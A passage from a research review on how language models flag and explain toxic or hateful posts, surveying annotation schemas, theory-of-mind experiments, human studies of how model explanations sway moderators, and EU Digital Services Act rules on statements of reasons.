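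The newest models in these studies are Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5. In *"You" Is Not Toxic*, Yue and Vance (2026) compared them with crowd ratings of 1.25 million news comments. Haiku labeled "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not the same sentence with "they" instead of "you". Among comments that people considered harmless, Haiku flagged 12% of those without a "you" and 51% of those with four or more, while a single human rater flagged 6% and 10%, respectively. The same bias might affect compliments like "your English is very good", which also address the listener directly, but Yue and Vance didn't test them.

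Showing the models the comment that a reply answers did not fix this, and it made their judgments less like people's in another respect. Yue and Vance measured how much more often toxic comments get toxic replies than harmless comments do. Showing the earlier comment raised this ratio from 2.48 to 3.36 for human raters but lowered it for all seven language models. People apparently find more hostility in a reply once they know what it answers, while the models detect less, perhaps because they treat an angry answer to an insult as justified.

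Instructions about context don't seem to be a substitute for understanding it. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested eight language-model systems on 300 posts containing slurs that some members of the targeted groups have reclaimed as terms of pride or friendship. At least five annotators from the group concerned had judged each post. None of the systems reliably agreed with these annotators, and all did worst on language that Black communities have reclaimed. The general-purpose models were fairly old, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, so current ones may do better. The annotators also assumed that each post's writer belonged to the group, which makes the question easier than it is for a model that has to guess who is speaking.

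Chance and Chang then added definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompt. Among the systems that accept such instructions, the definitions changed the models' explanations more than their decisions. A moderator who read only the new explanations could easily think the models had learned to tell the two uses apart.

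## Explaining what is conveyed instead of intent and effect: the toxic reasoning proposal

Three of the seven explanations in a COBRA frame describe someone's mental state: what the speaker intends, what the listener feels and what the listener concludes. Schouten, Markov and Vossen (2026), in *A Position Paper on Toxic Reasoning*, argue that a system should avoid such explanations where it can and state what a message conveys instead. In their proposal, called toxic reasoning, an explanation consists of a core claim and people's attitudes towards it.

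This is a position paper, supported by a mapping that expresses the categories of two existing datasets in the new terms. Schouten and colleagues trained no model for it. Three months later, they applied the idea to Reddit threads in *ToxiREX* (Schouten, Markov and Vossen, 2026), which allows a first test of their arguments.

### Cause, effect, form and meaning

Schouten and colleagues find that definitions of toxic language rest on one or more of four things:

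| Basis | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Why did the author write it? | The message "seeks to silence a minority" |
| Effect | What does it do to readers or the target group? | Google's Perspective tool defines a toxic comment as one likely to make people leave a discussion |
| Form | Which words does it use? | Swear words |
| Meaning | What does it state or imply? | A threat describes an intention to hurt someone |

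Some definitions also use each other's terms. One says that hate speech against immigrants includes insults, threats and "hateful expressions", so readers must already know what those are, and annotators may understand them differently.

The main argument is against explaining toxicity by the author's intent or the comment's effect. A model needs some idea of the readers and how they react to judge whether a comment will make people leave. Judging whether the author wants to silence a minority requires it to represent what the author expects the comment to achieve. Schouten and colleagues doubt that current language models can do either. A model may instead have learned which kinds of message usually go with which intentions. It could then often be right, but nobody would know which pattern it had used, so the stated intent would itself need an explanation.

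They also expect more disagreement about intent and effect than about meaning. A message affects readers only through its words or its perceived meaning, and guessing the intent usually requires working out the meaning first. Any disagreement about intent or effect therefore adds to disagreement about meaning.

This last step doesn't always hold. Listeners may disagree about which insult the book-club remark about free food implies but still agree that it is insulting. If the question about the effect is broad enough, people can agree on the answer without agreeing on the meaning.

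### What highlighted words miss

Schouten and colleagues also argue against highlighting the words responsible for a post's toxicity. In one comment from an earlier dataset, somebody calls another user "a paid liberal hack of stupidity". The annotators marked only "stupidity", but without that word the comment still calls the user a paid liberal hack.

Sometimes the harm depends on words outside the comment. Suppose one user jokes that a grin "just calls for a pie to the face", and another replies "A brick is more effective." The reply turns the joke into a suggestion of violence, but none of its words is objectionable. Highlighting the first comment too would blame a user who only joked about a pie for the violence in the reply.

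Schouten and colleagues propose keeping highlights but using each one to mark a specific element, such as the subject or what happens to the subject. These highlights are still hard to predict. In *ToxiREX*, they compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with human annotators using the Jaccard index, the number of words both marked divided by the number either marked. For English, it was 0.19 for the subject and 0.18 for the content. The gap is partly due to the instructions, since annotators had to mark every reference to the subject, including pronouns, while GPT-4o had to give the single most indicative stretch of text.

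### The schema, step by step

An annotator or model first identifies what a message implies, then describes the implication in five steps:

1. **Category.** The core claim concerns a situation (something that happens to the subject), a quality (what the subject is like) or a behaviour (what the subject does).
2. **Polarity.** The claim is positive or negative, and may compare the subject with someone else.
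3. **Subject.** The subject is an individual, an individual attacked as a member of a group, or a whole group. It may include the author, another participant in the conversation, or neither.
4. **Time and origin.** The claim is about the past, present or future. It arises from the choice of words, from the plain meaning of the sentence, or from its meaning in the conversation.
5. **Attitudes.** Does the author believe the claim, want it to be true, or seem committed to making it true? Would an ordinary person believe it or want it? Would an expert believe it?

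The attitudes separate messages with similar content, as three made-up remarks about losing a job show. "We'll make sure they get fired" is a threat, because the author expects the harm and intends to bring it about. "They ought to get fired" expresses only a desire, which the mapping puts under incitement. "We're the ones who always get fired" is about the author's own group, and the author doesn't want it to be true. It counts as a hateful grievance only if neither ordinary people nor experts would believe it.

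Under that last condition, a false grievance about a minority would no longer meet the definition if most people came to believe it, although it might then do more damage.

The schema might describe "we shouldn't lower our standards to hire more women" as follows. This illustration does not come from either paper.

| Trait | Hiring sentence |
|---|---|
| Core claim | women are less qualified |
| Category and polarity | negative quality |
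| Compared with | men |
| Subject | women as a whole group |
| Time | present |
| Origin | probably meaning in context |
| Author believes it | apparently |
| Author wants it to be true | no sign of this |
| Author is committed to making it true | no |
| Ordinary person believes it | many would not |
| Ordinary person wants it to be true | no |
| Expert believes it | no |

Under the mapping to Latent Hatred's classes, this is a stereotype no matter who says it. If a man says it, it also fits inferiority language, which compares the target with the speaker's own group.

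The table omits whether the speaker meant to offend, the point on which Sap and colleagues' frame and the COBRA frame disagree. The schema's "intention" is narrower, a commitment to the claim that the message itself conveys. Someone can imply that women are less qualified in order to hurt a colleague without intending to make any woman less qualified.

### Do annotators agree more about meaning?

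For *ToxiREX*, three annotators per language labelled just under 3,000 comments in six languages, with the preceding conversation visible. Agreement on whether a comment might be toxic averaged a Fleiss' kappa of 0.42. Where all three found a toxic implication, Schouten and colleagues report these averages for describing it:

| Question | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Whose group is the subject? | 0.36 |
| Situation, quality or behaviour? | 0.24 |
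| Positive, neutral or negative? | 0.14 |
| Does it play into a known stereotype? | 0.03 |

These figures come from only 205 comments. The polarity figure is low partly because nearly all the implications are negative, which makes chance agreement high. But agreement on stereotypes is practically at chance level. Annotators have to interpret the term "known stereotype", so the schema still has the problem of borrowed definitions.

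Agreement can be low without any annotator being wrong, because each chose the implication they considered most important. For example, one comment connects the earthquake in Turkey with President Erdoğan's turn away from secularism. One annotator described harm to Muslim Turks and another described bad behaviour by Erdoğan, and the comment supports both interpretations.

Schouten and colleagues examined 47 English comments to find out how often this happens. All three annotators had initially chosen the same category for 38% of the comments. After they corrected their mistakes and accepted each other's answers where these were also right, agreement rose to 72%. Agreement on the whole claim rose from 4% to 43%. The annotators reviewed their own work and could see the others' answers, which makes agreement easier.

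There is no good evidence yet that meaning is less subjective than intent or effect. A direct test would have the same people describe all three for the same posts. *HateMirage* comes closest to this. In its human evaluation, agreement was lower on "implication" than on target or intent. These implications are social consequences such as scapegoating, which Schouten and colleagues would call effects, so the result fits their doubts about effects better than their doubts about intent.

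The complaint that a stated intent leaves the inference unexplained also applies to the schema. A moderator who reads "Negative quality, women" still can't see how the word "to" leads to that conclusion. But the mapping has one advantage for faithfulness. If a program derives the category from the traits by a fixed rule, the traits are the reason for the category, even if nobody knows how the model arrived at the traits.

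The *ToxiREX* experiments don't use this advantage. Their fine-tuned model, XLM-RoBERTa, predicts all the answers at once, so its toxicity label doesn't follow from the traits. GPT-4o, prompted without examples, produced a claim that exactly or nearly matched at least one annotator's for 23 of the 47 comments, and found no implication in 14. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may well do better.

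### Can models reason about minds?

Describing attitudes also requires some reasoning about minds, although Schouten and colleagues count only attitudes that a reader can infer from the message and its context. GPT-4o had trouble describing them. Where its claim matched an annotator's, it chose the same point as the annotator on a five-point scale for the author's belief in 9 of 20 cases, for an expert's belief in 2 of 17, and for the author's wishes in none of 9. Many of its errors were only one point off, but a model that always answered "medium" would often come that close.

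Other experiments suggest that small models can recognise a state of mind much more easily than they can predict what follows from it. Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, tested three open models on questions about short stories. Llama 3.1 8B recognised the characters' mental states 99.4% of the time but predicted their behaviour correctly only 28.9% of the time, where guessing between the two options would give 50%. Reminding the model of the character's mental state raised its accuracy on behaviour to 63.2%. This suggests that models explaining harm would have more trouble with cognitive reactions, which include what a person will do next, than with simple beliefs and intentions.

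Stronger models can keep track of who knows what. In *Beyond Sally-Anne*, Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026) had pairs of models try to pick the same word from a list of four without communicating. Each player had a profession, and in one version only the first player knew the other's. The first player should then choose the word that suits the second player's profession, because the second player has no reason to pick anything else. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded nearly every time, while most of the other 13 models succeeded 20% to 30% of the time.

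When neither player knew the other's profession, even Gemini struggled unless the prompt told it to think about what the other player knew. Many failures came from treating private knowledge as shared. A model that made the same mistake about a clumsy compliment might assume the listener knows the speaker meant it kindly.

Models' internal activity also provides some evidence. *They Infer What You Meant* (2026) reports that a simple classifier can detect from this activity whether a user wants recognition or an evaluation, even if the user never says so. When trained on emotionally warm messages and tested on neutral ones, the classifier scored 0.63 to 0.83. A baseline that only counted words scored 0.65, so the lower results mean little. Wanting recognition is also very different from wanting to demean someone.

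A model may also infer intent from the wrong information. In Kim and colleagues' experiment with swapped identities, models labeled the speaker malicious 39.2% of the time when a white person joked to a Black person and 25.6% when the roles were reversed. For a straight person joking to a gay person, the figures were 32.5% and 19.8%. This looks like the kind of statistical association that Schouten and colleagues worry about. Asking what the speaker believes, rather than intends, might not remove it.

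Their doubt about feasibility is therefore better supported for reactions than for intentions, and for small models than for the strongest ones. Of these experiments, only the one with jokes uses material close to harmful statements.

### Why moderators may still need intent and reactions

Platforms write intent into their rules, and *The Unappreciated Role of Intent in Algorithmic Moderation of Social Media Content* (Wang, Koneru and colleagues, 2024) quotes policies from X, Meta and TikTok. Instagram, for example, may allow users to share hate speech in order to challenge it, if they make that intent clear. The schema can handle simple cases like this, because someone who condemns a statement evidently doesn't believe it. It is less clear whose attitude counts when one person writes a post, another shares it and a third pays to promote it.

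Wang and colleagues agree that intent is hard to infer from a short text. They describe a classifier that flags "I'm going to kill you if you leave the dishes for me again" as a threat. They propose keeping intent and giving annotators and models more context.

The argument for considering effects is that they are the reason for moderating at all. Meta justifies its *Hateful conduct* policy on the grounds that people speak more freely when they don't feel attacked for who they are, which is an effect. But it defines hateful conduct as "direct attacks against people" on the basis of protected characteristics such as race or sex, which is closer to meaning. Harm can therefore be the reason for a rule even if moderators don't judge each post by the harm it causes.

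This works less well when the listener receives a different message from the one the speaker meant. The man who compliments a non-white colleague's English may not believe the stereotype that the colleague hears. An annotator can record the implication and mark the author's belief in it as low, but there is no field for the target group's attitude to it. Schouten and colleagues considered adding one but decided against it because they knew of no category of toxic language that depends on that attitude.

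Berezin and colleagues' definition comes close to being such a category, since it depends on the stress a message causes. They also avoid predicting reactions by measuring them:

toxicity of a post = number of negative replies / number of replies.

This requires no theory of the reader's mind. However, the replies arrive after the harm, and they may be approving on a forum that shares the prejudice. Berezin and colleagues object in turn that content-based definitions can treat legitimate political disagreement as hate speech.

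Schouten and colleagues admit that a statement's meaning isn't always enough to explain why it is harmful. When a man explains something to a woman who hasn't asked, the explanation may contain nothing sexist. The insult is in what apparently caused him to give it, which is his belief that she needs it.

### Stereotypes by scope and trait

A study from September 2026 also breaks implied statements into parts, but with a practical purpose: writing better replies to hate speech. Damo, Urios Alacreu and colleagues (2026), in *Deconstructing Stereotypes*, annotated 496 hateful messages in English, Spanish and Italian. For each stereotype, annotators recorded its scope:

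- universal, a claim about every member of the group;
- majority, a claim about most members or the group in general;
- essentialist, a claim that the trait is inborn or fixed.

They also chose among six types of trait, such as intellectual inferiority, criminal threat or economic burden. "Women are less qualified" would probably be a majority claim about intellectual inferiority. Scope matters when replying because one counterexample refutes a universal claim but not a majority claim. Schouten and colleagues' schema doesn't make this distinction, and Damo and colleagues' scheme doesn't include attitudes.

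Agreement was far higher than in *ToxiREX*, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.77 to 0.92 for scope and 0.76 to 0.89 for trait. But the material was easier, because about four in five of the stereotypes are explicit and the messages come from a curated dataset rather than Reddit arguments.

Damo and colleagues then had several models write replies with different information in the prompt. Three native speakers per language rated the replies of the best model, Ministral, to 25 messages. The ratings below are averages over the three languages, on a scale from 1 to 5:

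| Information given besides the message | Rating | Times preferred, of 225 | BERTScore, English | BERTScore, Spanish | BERTScore, Italian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.76 | 11 | 0.845 | 0.663 | 0.660 |
| Implied statement | 3.60 | 10 | 0.844 | 0.653 | 0.658 |
| Annotations | 4.39 | 71 | 0.832 | 0.660 | 0.656 |
| Both | 4.55 | 133 | 0.838 | 0.659 | 0.652 |

The annotations helped a lot, but the implied statement alone didn't. BERTScore, which here compares each reply with a human-written one, was highest in every language for the model with no extra information, yet readers preferred that model's reply only 11 times. The differences in BERTScore are tiny, but a researcher who relied on it would have concluded that the annotations were useless.

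It is less certain that the annotations helped by identifying the stereotype correctly. In one printed pair of replies to a post insulting women who want abortions, the reply written with both kinds of information is about twice as long. Two of the six rating criteria reward the number of facts or arguments, which favours longer replies. The longer reply also begins by denying that such women are "morally weak" or "criminal". The post calls them neither, but one of the trait labels is "Moral and Criminal Threat", so the model seems to have rebutted the label. Giving the model randomly chosen labels would show how much of the improvement depends on correct labels. People supplied the labels here, but a deployed system would have to predict them.

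## GPT-3 explanations and the people who read them: quality, persuasion and error

Most of the human ratings so far measure how good an explanation seems to a reader, not whether it helps the reader make the right decision about a post. Wang, Hee and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Evaluating GPT-3 Generated Explanations for Hateful Content Moderation* by having OpenAI's GPT-3 argue both that a tweet was hateful and that it wasn't, then asking people to judge the tweet. GPT-3 and the other models in the 2023 experiments are now many generations old, so their scores are mainly of historical interest. How people responded to the explanations is still relevant, and experiments from 2026 have found similar effects.

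### Explanations for the right and the wrong verdict

Wang and colleagues took 100 tweets from *HateXplain*, in which three annotators label each post. They chose 25 tweets that all three annotators had called normal, 25 that two had called normal, 25 that two had called hateful, and 25 that all three had called hateful. GPT-3 then explained each tweet in response to three kinds of prompt:

- a direct one, "Please explain why this tweet is hateful" (or "non-hateful");
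- the same request followed by "Let's think step-by-step";
- a neutral one, "What is the context of the tweet?"

The first two prompts produced explanations for both verdicts, so one explanation in each pair defended the wrong label.

The survey had three rounds, each with different people. In the first, respondents saw only the tweet and rated its hatefulness from 1 to 5. In the second, they also read one explanation, for either verdict. In the third, they read the explanations for both verdicts side by side, or the neutral one. The 2,400 respondents, all in the United States, were spread over eight conditions and 100 tweets, which leaves only three people per tweet in each condition.

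Respondents who read explanations also rated them from 1 to 5 for fluency (grammar and structure), informativeness (new information, such as background), persuasiveness (whether it seems convincing) and soundness (whether it seems valid and logical). The last column below is the change in the tweet's average hatefulness rating from the first round.

| Label | GPT-3 argued | Prompt | Fluency | Informativeness | Persuasiveness | Soundness | Change in hatefulness |
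|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hateful | hateful | direct | 3.85 | 3.75 | 3.60 | 3.70 | −0.02 |
| hateful | not hateful | direct | 3.04 | 2.59 | 2.33 | 2.35 | −0.39 |
| hateful | hateful | step by step | 3.65 | 3.51 | 3.38 | 3.65 | +0.43 |
| hateful | not hateful | step by step | 3.42 | 3.39 | 2.79 | 2.88 | −0.15 |
| not hateful | hateful | direct | 3.91 | 3.65 | 3.37 | 3.49 | +0.48 |
| not hateful | not hateful | direct | 3.33 | 3.21 | 3.03 | 3.14 | −0.43 |
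| not hateful | hateful | step by step | 3.63 | 3.55 | 3.27 | 3.47 | +0.09 |
| not hateful | not hateful | step by step | 3.65 | 3.65 | 3.21 | 3.41 | −0.47 |

When a tweet was hateful, readers rated a direct explanation of why it was hateful as more persuasive (3.60) than an incorrect one arguing that it wasn't (2.33).

For tweets labelled not hateful, the direct explanation for the wrong verdict, that the tweet was hateful, scored higher on all four scales than the one for the correct verdict. Wang and colleagues note that some of these tweets contain slurs or swear words, which makes it hard to argue that they are harmless. Many readers may also have disagreed with the label, since they rated these tweets 3.16 for hatefulness on average without any explanation, slightly above the middle of the scale. A researcher who used the ratings to pick the better explanation would have picked the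 one that contradicts the dataset.

The neutral explanations had the lowest ratings, with a persuasiveness of only 1.86 for hateful tweets. Many of them just summarised the tweet. The neutral explanations still lowered readers' hatefulness ratings for tweets labelled not hateful, from 3.16 to 2.82.

### Persuasiveness ratings and actual persuasion

The explanations with the lowest persuasiveness score in the table (2.33) reduced the hatefulness ratings of hateful tweets by 0.39, while those with the highest score (3.60) left the ratings unchanged. Readers already considered these tweets hateful, so the ratings had less room to rise, but the step-by-step explanations raised them despite a lower persuasiveness score.

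Across the eight rows, the Spearman correlation between rated persuasiveness and the shift in the intended direction is about −0.07. Eight averages are too few to rule out a relationship, but they give no evidence that persuasiveness ratings are a good measure of how much an explanation influences people.

One of the tweets says, roughly, that someone should ban the Nazis before worrying about the writer's tweets. Without an explanation, three readers rated its hatefulness 2, 2 and 4. GPT-3's direct argument that the tweet is hateful is that it plays down Nazi ideology, which is close to the opposite of what it says. Three other readers gave this argument an average of 2.0 for persuasiveness but rated the tweet's hatefulness 4, 1 and 4, so the majority verdict changed from not hateful to hateful.

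### What the 20% figure measures

Wang and colleagues write in their introduction that GPT-3's explanations can cause people to misclassify roughly 20% of tweets. Readers' ratings of 1 or 2 count as not hateful and 4 or 5 as hateful, and the majority of three readers decides the verdict. A tweet counts as misclassified if the verdict of readers who saw an explanation differs from that of the first-round readers, who saw none, regardless of the dataset's label. The introduction doesn't tie the 20% to a particular prompt. In the results, explanations arguing for either verdict and neutral explanations all misled readers.

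Some of these changes would have happened without any explanation, because different people judged the tweets in each round. Suppose each reader has an 80% chance of giving a tweet its usual verdict. The majority of three readers then gives that verdict 89.6% of the time, and two separate groups of three disagree on 2 × 0.896 × 0.104 = 18.6% of tweets, which is almost the whole 20%. The original annotators had disagreed on half the tweets, so this much variation between readers is realistic. A second group of readers without explanations would have shown how many verdicts change by chance.

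The shifts in average hatefulness are better evidence that the explanations influenced people. Five of the eight shifts in the table are significant at the 1% level, and all five are in the direction GPT-3's explanations supported.

Showing both explanations side by side nearly removed these shifts. The averages changed by −0.03 to +0.15, none significantly. Many verdicts still changed when readers saw both direct explanations, but fewer changed when they saw both step-by-step ones. Wang and colleagues treat the remaining changes as errors caused by the explanations, but one would also expect chance to change some verdicts while leaving the averages about the same.

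The length of the paired step-by-step explanations was a practical problem. They averaged 173 words, compared with 75 for the direct pairs, and 69 of the 300 people who received the longer pairs never scrolled to the end. A person who reads only the first half of a balanced explanation sees only one side. Excluding those 69 people further reduced the number of changed verdicts.

### ChatGPT against human-written explanations

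Huang, Kwak and An (2023), in *Is ChatGPT better than Human Annotators?*, compared explanations from the January 2023 version of ChatGPT with the references in Latent Hatred. They asked ChatGPT three times whether each of 795 tweets was implicitly hateful and why. ChatGPT agreed with the dataset's label for 80% of the tweets. All 795 are labelled hateful, so this figure doesn't measure how often ChatGPT wrongly labels a tweet as hateful.

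Crowdworkers rated the human and ChatGPT explanations for 100 tweets from 1 to 7 on clarity and informativeness. ChatGPT's were clearer (5.39 against 4.68), and informativeness did not differ significantly. The difference in clarity is unsurprising, since the annotators had written short phrases and ChatGPT wrote full sentences. The informativeness ratings may be slightly unfair to ChatGPT, because they measured how well a text explains why the tweet is hateful, and some of ChatGPT's randomly chosen answers were probably explanations of why it wasn't.

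The more interesting experiment used the 159 tweets for which ChatGPT's answer was "not hateful" or uncertain. Crowdworkers judged each one as hateful (+1), not hateful (−1) or unsure (0):

| What crowdworkers saw | Average |
|---|---|
| Tweet only | −0.41 |
| Tweet and ChatGPT's explanation | −0.52 |
| Tweet and the human-written explanation | +0.29 |

A short phrase from an annotator moved the average verdict from not hateful to hateful. Readers may have seen a meaning they had missed, or they may have accepted the phrase because it was presented as the explanation. The experiment can't distinguish between these possibilities, and no one independently established which verdicts were right.

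Huang and colleagues also conclude that ChatGPT's explanations reinforced what people already thought. Their evidence is the difference between −0.41 and −0.52, for which they report an impossible *t*-statistic of −13.75. Each tweet's score is an average of three answers, and even with the smallest possible spread, a gap of 0.11 between two sets of 159 tweets would give a *t* of only about 6 or 7. The reported value would fit the much larger gap between −0.52 and +0.29. If so, the same spread gives a *t* of about 1.9 for the 0.11 gap, just short of the usual 5% significance level.

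ChatGPT could also justify more than one verdict on the same tweet. For a tweet asking whether "identitarianism" had a better future than the "alt-right" label, it gave verdicts of yes, no and unclear, each with a plausible reason. A moderator who read only one of these answers would not be able to tell that the verdicts varied.

### BiasX: showing moderators the implied stereotype

In Wang and colleagues' study there was no agreed right answer to compare readers with. Zhang, Nanduri and colleagues (2023), in *BiasX*, chose posts with clearer answers, so they could measure whether explanations made decisions more accurate. They asked 454 crowdworkers to act as moderators for 30 posts from Sap and colleagues' corpus. Ten posts were easy. The other twenty were posts that a toxicity classifier had got wrong but whose labels at least two of the authors considered unambiguous:

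- ten toxic posts that look harmless, such as one telling somebody to let a boy carry something out because it is "too heavy for you";
- ten harmless posts that look toxic, such as a complaint about the rain, full of swear words and in capitals.

Each crowdworker saw no explanation, only the target group, an explanation by GPT-3.5, or one written by the researchers. Explanations for toxic posts named the target group and the implied stereotype, while those for harmless posts gave a reason such as "Uses profanity without prejudice or hate".

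The table shows how often the explanations and the crowdworkers were right. The column for no explanation isn't in the paper's table. Its values are the accuracy with expert explanations minus the reported gains.

| Posts | GPT-3.5's explanations correct | No explanation | With GPT-3.5 | With experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard, toxic | 60% | 56.9% | 56.4% | 64.1% |
| Hard, harmless | 90% | 72.4% | 77.7% | 80.1% |
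| All 30 | 83.3% | 75.7% | 77.4% | 80.4% |

Expert explanations raised accuracy by 7.2 points on hard toxic posts and 7.7 points on hard harmless ones. According to the abstract, GPT-3.5's explanations raised it by 2.4 points on hard toxic posts, but the accuracies imply a loss of 0.5 points. The 2.4 is the average of that loss and a 5.3-point gain on hard harmless posts, so the abstract probably mislabels it. If so, GPT-3.5's explanations didn't help with the subtle prejudice they are supposed to reveal.

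This is probably because good and bad explanations cancelled each other out. For one post with a stereotype about transgender people, GPT-3.5's explanation raised accuracy by 20.5 points, slightly more than the expert one did. For another toxic post, which GPT-3.5 explained as harmless, only 39.8% of the crowdworkers who saw the explanation judged the post correctly, compared with 55.4% of those who saw none.

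The crowdworkers' opinions didn't reflect this difference in quality. When asked whether the explanations had made them more aware of subtle stereotypes, 77.1% of those who read GPT-3.5's explanations agreed, as did 78.1% of those who read the experts'.

Even correct explanations had a limited effect, since crowdworkers with expert explanations still got more than a third of their decisions on hard toxic posts wrong. Explanations also raised the median decision time from 10.6 seconds to about 15. Naming only the target group added about as much time, so the delay didn't come only from reading more text. Each set had only ten posts, so a different selection could easily have changed the size of these effects.

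### Professional moderators at Snapchat

Crowdworkers may need an explanation because they barely know the rules, whereas professional moderators apply them all day. Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024), in *Explainability and Hate Speech*, had 25 moderators from Snapchat judge 2,400 posts each, 800 in each of three settings:

- the post alone;
- the post with a generic explanation, which was the text of the rule it supposedly broke;
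- the post with a structured explanation, which highlighted parts of the post and labelled them, for instance as the target or as a dehumanising comparison.

Calabrese and colleagues varied the order of the settings between moderators. They took the explanations from an existing dataset because the best model for writing structured explanations had an F1 of only 53%. They included errors to imitate a fairly good model. In each setting, 10% of the posts broke no rule but came with an explanation of a supposed violation, and another 10% broke a rule but came with a wrong explanation.

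Structured explanations saved moderators an average of 1.34 seconds per post, or 7.4% of the usual 18.14 seconds. Over 800 posts, which take about four hours, a moderator would save 18 minutes. Generic explanations made no difference (0.02 seconds). Structured explanations made nine of the 25 moderators significantly faster and three slower. All three of the slower ones had started with this setting, so they may have needed time to get used to the unfamiliar posts.

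Neither kind of explanation changed accuracy significantly, even on the posts with planted errors. This is encouraging after the BiasX results, but it doesn't prove that professionals are immune to wrong explanations. The posts came from a dataset where one can usually mark the offending words, so a moderator could check an explanation at a glance, whereas a claim about what a post implies is much harder to check. Calabrese and colleagues also measured accuracy against crowdworkers' labels, which may be less reliable than the moderators' judgments.

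The moderators strongly preferred the structured explanations (84%). When shown generic ones, 80% looked at them only when in doubt and 12% ignored them. The moderators said their doubts usually came from slang, unknown words or symbols, and missing cultural context. Highlighting an unfamiliar word doesn't explain it, so Calabrese and colleagues suggest adding free-text explanations for such posts. They expect this to improve accuracy but not speed.

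### Experiments from 2026

Studies of professional moderators using current models are hard to find, but three experiments from 2026 test related situations with other participants. The one closest to Wang and colleagues' paired explanations, *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues, 2026), is about reporting illegal posts. In it, 450 people in Germany chose which legal provision a post violated, such as the ones on hate speech or incitement. One group had no help, a second saw a single suggestion with a reason for it, and a third saw arguments for and against several provisions. Everyone with AI help received correct advice on one illegal post and deliberately wrong advice on another.

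| | One suggestion with a reason | Arguments for and against |
|---|---|---|
| Correct choices when the AI was wrong | 46.0% | 74.0% |
| Correct choices when the AI was right | 86.7% | 82.0% |
| Median time when the AI was right | 204 seconds | 236 seconds |

Arguments on both sides made people much better at resisting bad advice. They may also have made people slightly worse at following good advice, although that difference isn't significant. Taking the numbers at face value, if *e* is the share of cases in which the AI is wrong, arguments on both sides give better results overall when

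28.0 × *e* > 4.7 × (1 − *e*),

which is when *e* is above about 14%. GPT-3.5's explanations of hard toxic posts in BiasX were wrong 40% of the time. For a current model that is rarely wrong, a single suggestion could be the better choice, and it is faster.

The two displays differed in more than balance. The single suggestion was already highlighted, while the other version preselected nothing and used placeholders for some of its arguments. Part of the 28-point advantage may come from making people choose for themselves. Neither kind of help improved the reasons participants wrote in their reports, even where their decisions improved.

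Short explanations can also improve decisions if a model learns to write ones that are useful. For Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2026), in *ComplLLM*, the value of an explanation is

best attainable accuracy with the explanation and an existing recommendation − best attainable accuracy with the recommendation alone.

They used this as the reward when training Qwen3-8B to point out relevant features of a text that the recommendation had missed. In a preregistered study, 232 people judged whether conversations between a person and a chatbot were toxic. Each participant saw a recommendation, which was the verdict of one demographic group of annotators. The correct answer was the majority verdict of all annotators.

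People were 60.9% accurate with the model's explanations and 49.8% accurate without them. With only a prediction from another fine-tuned model, they were 48.2% accurate, even though that prediction was, in theory, the most informative help available. They apparently made better use of a reason they could check than of an unexplained answer. Still, 61% is low for a yes/no question, and "correct" here means agreeing with the majority, which is a questionable standard when groups differ.

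*The explanation makes sense* (2026) found the same risk as Wang and colleagues did, but in a different task. In the study, 124 people judged the political leaning of news articles, some of them with GPT-4's explanations. The explanations made people more confident and more consistent with each other, but moved them towards GPT-4's answers when those answers contradicted the reference labels. Greater agreement between annotators who have all read the same model's explanations is therefore weak evidence that they are right.

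### What the EU requires platforms to tell users

People whose posts a platform removes also need an explanation. Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires hosting services to give users a "clear and specific statement of reasons" when they restrict content as illegal or against their terms. The requirement covers removing or demoting a post, stopping payments and suspending an account, with some exceptions, such as for deceptive high-volume advertising.

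Imagine that a platform removes the sentence "we shouldn't lower our standards to hire more women" under an invented rule against demeaning generalisations. A language model could supply only part of the statement:

| Required information | Possible source |
|---|---|
| What the platform did and, where relevant, for how long and in which countries | The platform's records |
| The facts and circumstances it relied on, including, where relevant, whether someone reported the post | The platform's records and a faithful account of the decision |
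| Any use of automated means | The platform's records |
| The law or rule it applied, and why the post breaks it | A model could draft this: "The sentence implies that women are less qualified" |
| How to challenge the decision | Standard text |

An implied statement would help most in the fourth row. Article 17 also requires the information to be "as precise and specific as reasonably possible" and to let the user appeal effectively. An implied statement gives the user a specific claim to dispute, unlike a notice that the post "violated our guidelines".

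In practice, many notices seem vague. According to *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (2026), over 99.8% of statements rest on the platform's own terms rather than the law, and most say little more than that the post violated those terms. No official guidance defines how specific a statement has to be. GFF, a German civil rights organisation, has filed a complaint alleging that TikTok systematically gives only generic explanations that ignore the circumstances of each case. Such notices may also affect how users see the platform. *Who, Why, and How* (2026) cites earlier research in which pointing users to general guidelines made moderation seem less fair, while transparent explanations increased trust.

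Platforms also send their statements, without personal data, to a public EU database. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) notes that studies have found large differences in what platforms submit. Researchers have tried to make these statements more informative with language models. *LLMs to the Rescue* (Aspromonte, Ferraris and colleagues, 2024) links statements from Booking.com, Reddit and LinkedIn to the relevant sections of the platforms' terms, and reports that this makes the decisions easier to interpret. *Linking Transparency and Accountability* (Eßer and Spanakis, 2025) does something similar for TikTok, whose users often can't tell which rule they have broken.

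Both systems work after the decision, so they find the clause that best fits the statement, which may not be the one the platform applied. Likewise, an implied statement that a model writes after the removal can be plausible without matching the actual reason for the removal. Article 17 requires the platform to give the facts it relied on, so plausibility alone seems insufficient. A platform could avoid the problem by having a moderator or model write the explanation first and then basing the decision on it.

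If the user complains, Article 20 requires that qualified staff supervise the decision and that it not be solely automated. The reviewer may read the model's argument for removing the post before forming their own opinion. Sekwenz and colleagues' results suggest that the reviewer should also see the strongest argument for restoring it.

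## HateXScore and language models as judges: scoring without a reference explanation

BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore all need a reference explanation, but *HateXScore* does not. Yujia Hu and Roy Ka-Wei Lee designed it to test four properties of an explanation that a program can check automatically. Other researchers give the post and the explanation to a second language model and ask it to grade the explanation. Neither approach needs a reference, but HateXScore does need the model that wrote the explanation, because it runs that model again on an altered post.

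### Four checks and an average

Let *p* be the probability that the model gives to a post being hateful. The four parts are:

- **Hate-type check (HTC).** This is 1 if the explanation contains a conclusion such as "text is hateful" or "text is non-hateful", and 0 otherwise.
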